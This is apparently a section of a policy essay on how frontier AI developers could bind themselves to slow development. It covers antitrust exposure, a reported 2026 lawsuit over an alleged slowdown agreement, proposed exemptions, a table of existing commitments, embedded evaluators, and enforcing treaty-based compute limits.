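AI developers that use a common evaluator could still face antitrust risk. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit claiming that casino hotels in Atlantic City fixed room prices through shared software. The hotels allegedly gave the software private data on prices and occupancy. An evaluator for several AI developers would be safer if it reported only whether each developer had kept to the limit and did not pass on any developer's plans to the others.

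AI developers already face this legal risk. On 18 September 2026, subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down, which would reduce the value of their subscriptions. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the suit claims that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace and his rivals publicly agreed.

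The plaintiffs do not object if a company slows down on its own or asks the government for regulation, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). They will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and publicly supporting the same proposal is not necessarily an agreement. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could make companies more reluctant to put specific limits in writing.

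### Proposals to change the law

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Later requests from AI companies seem to have been broader. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that they asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

Officials were sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from new rivals. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work but offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. The department was reportedly considering new guidance.

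Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and many favoured agency guidance. No public sign of a waiver had appeared by early December. The Justice Department issued guidance on AI on 3 December, but STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes it as advice to prosecutors on judging companies' compliance programmes.

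Felstead's proposals would give a pacing contract different degrees of protection:

- **An amended research act** could allow pauses that respond to narrowly defined dangers through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. This would help most, because it deals directly with output restrictions.
- **An exemption for sharing information**, modelled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, would make breaches and dangers easier to report. It would not clearly protect a promise to slow down.
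- **New agency guidelines** could create a safe harbour for joint safety research, but would not stop private lawsuits.
- **A business review letter** tells companies whether the Justice Department currently intends to sue over a proposed agreement. The department may decline to give an answer, or change its mind later.

A business review letter is available now, but a contract with large penalties needs more lasting protection. If a party could escape payment by persuading a court that the contract was illegal, the penalty would deter very little. Felstead's first proposal comes closest to preventing this, because the rule of reason would at least require a court to consider the benefits of a pause, though the court could still find the contract unlawful.

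If an antitrust exemption covered any safety agreement between AI companies, two developers might use it to protect a deal that excluded the third. An exemption only for agreements open to every leading developer on equal terms would give such two-party deals less protection and reduce the risk of a cartel against newcomers.

### What developers have promised so far

None of the public commitments made in 2026 is a binding contract between developers.

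| Commitment | Whom it binds | Who could detect a breach | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause policy, February | Anthropic, which can change it | Mainly its own staff | Reputation |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Nobody | No specific promise to check | None |
| Embedded evaluators, September | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own announcements | The evaluators | Reputation |
| White House accord, September | Six companies, voluntarily | Each company's auditor and board committee | Reputation and perhaps government goodwill |

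Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. If every developer followed this rule, only a clear leader would pause, and a close race would continue. The change also illustrates Bernholz's point about internal promises, because Anthropic could revise its pledge without a rival's consent.

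The employees who signed the July letter asked governments to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. The letter did not commit their employers to anything, but the plaintiffs in the antitrust case cite it as evidence that coordination began before September. Employees could still help detect breaches of a future agreement, especially if the law protected those who reported them. Connecticut has adopted such protections for internal reports about AI risks.

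Amodei's September proposal had three steps. The first would give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's, so they could report incidents as they occurred. Anthropic promised to accept such evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The second step would have companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards, and perhaps on limits to training compute or to the use of AI in AI research. The third would extend coordination to other governments.

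Only the first step can begin without an agreement between competitors. Even if evaluators detected breaches sooner, they would have no power to fine a company or stop a training run. Amodei compared them to the supervisors stationed inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority, whereas AI evaluators would depend on the company's continued permission and possibly its money. *The American Conservative* claims that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for this work.

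The White House accord has more signatories, but a company can meet all of its milestones and still race. The auditor could later check compliance with a common limit, but the companies would first have to agree on that limit and the penalty for breaching it.

### Agreements across borders

If developers in different countries signed a pacing contract, they could agree on arbitration and place their deposits with a neutral institution. They would still need protection under each country's competition law, since an American waiver would not bind the European Commission or courts elsewhere. Felstead suggests looking at the EU's block exemptions and Australia's class exemptions, which allow defined kinds of cooperation without approving each agreement separately.

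A treaty could avoid this problem by requiring each government to impose the limits by law. But no court automatically has authority over a government that fails to impose them. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and it cannot seize a country's data centres to enforce a judgment.

Other countries could respond by restricting trade. The World Trade Organization can allow a country that wins a dispute to suspend trade benefits worth as much as the harm it is suffering. This resembles a penalty clause based on full compensation, but it normally excludes harm done before the deadline for compliance. In the three-developer example, if a ruling took two periods and the others kept pacing while they waited, a developer racing alone would gain 6 before any penalty began. An AI treaty would therefore need provisional measures,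 advance deposits or fines for past breaches.

Scholefield and colleagues propose giving safety institutes the power to pause development, and these institutes could act much faster than a court. But the developer's own government would probably have to enforce the pause, and it might be reluctant to stop a national champion. The institutes could also disagree about the evidence, since small changes to the wording of a test can alter a model's results. The UK's institute has warned that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

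If the tests were inconclusive, whether a developer could continue would depend on who had the burden of proof. The developer could continue if the institutes had to prove danger, but would have to stop if developers had to prove safety, as some of the proposals in the review recommend. Requiring proof of safety would risk halting harmless work.

A limit on training compute is easier to measure but needs regular revision. Under one proposal in the review, states would meet at least once a year to revise it, while other researchers favour revisions as often as every couple of months. If every change needed unanimous consent, a single state could block a stricter limit that all the others wanted. The parties could let a technical body adjust the limit within agreed bounds, but they would have to give up their veto over those changes before knowing which countries would lose most from them.
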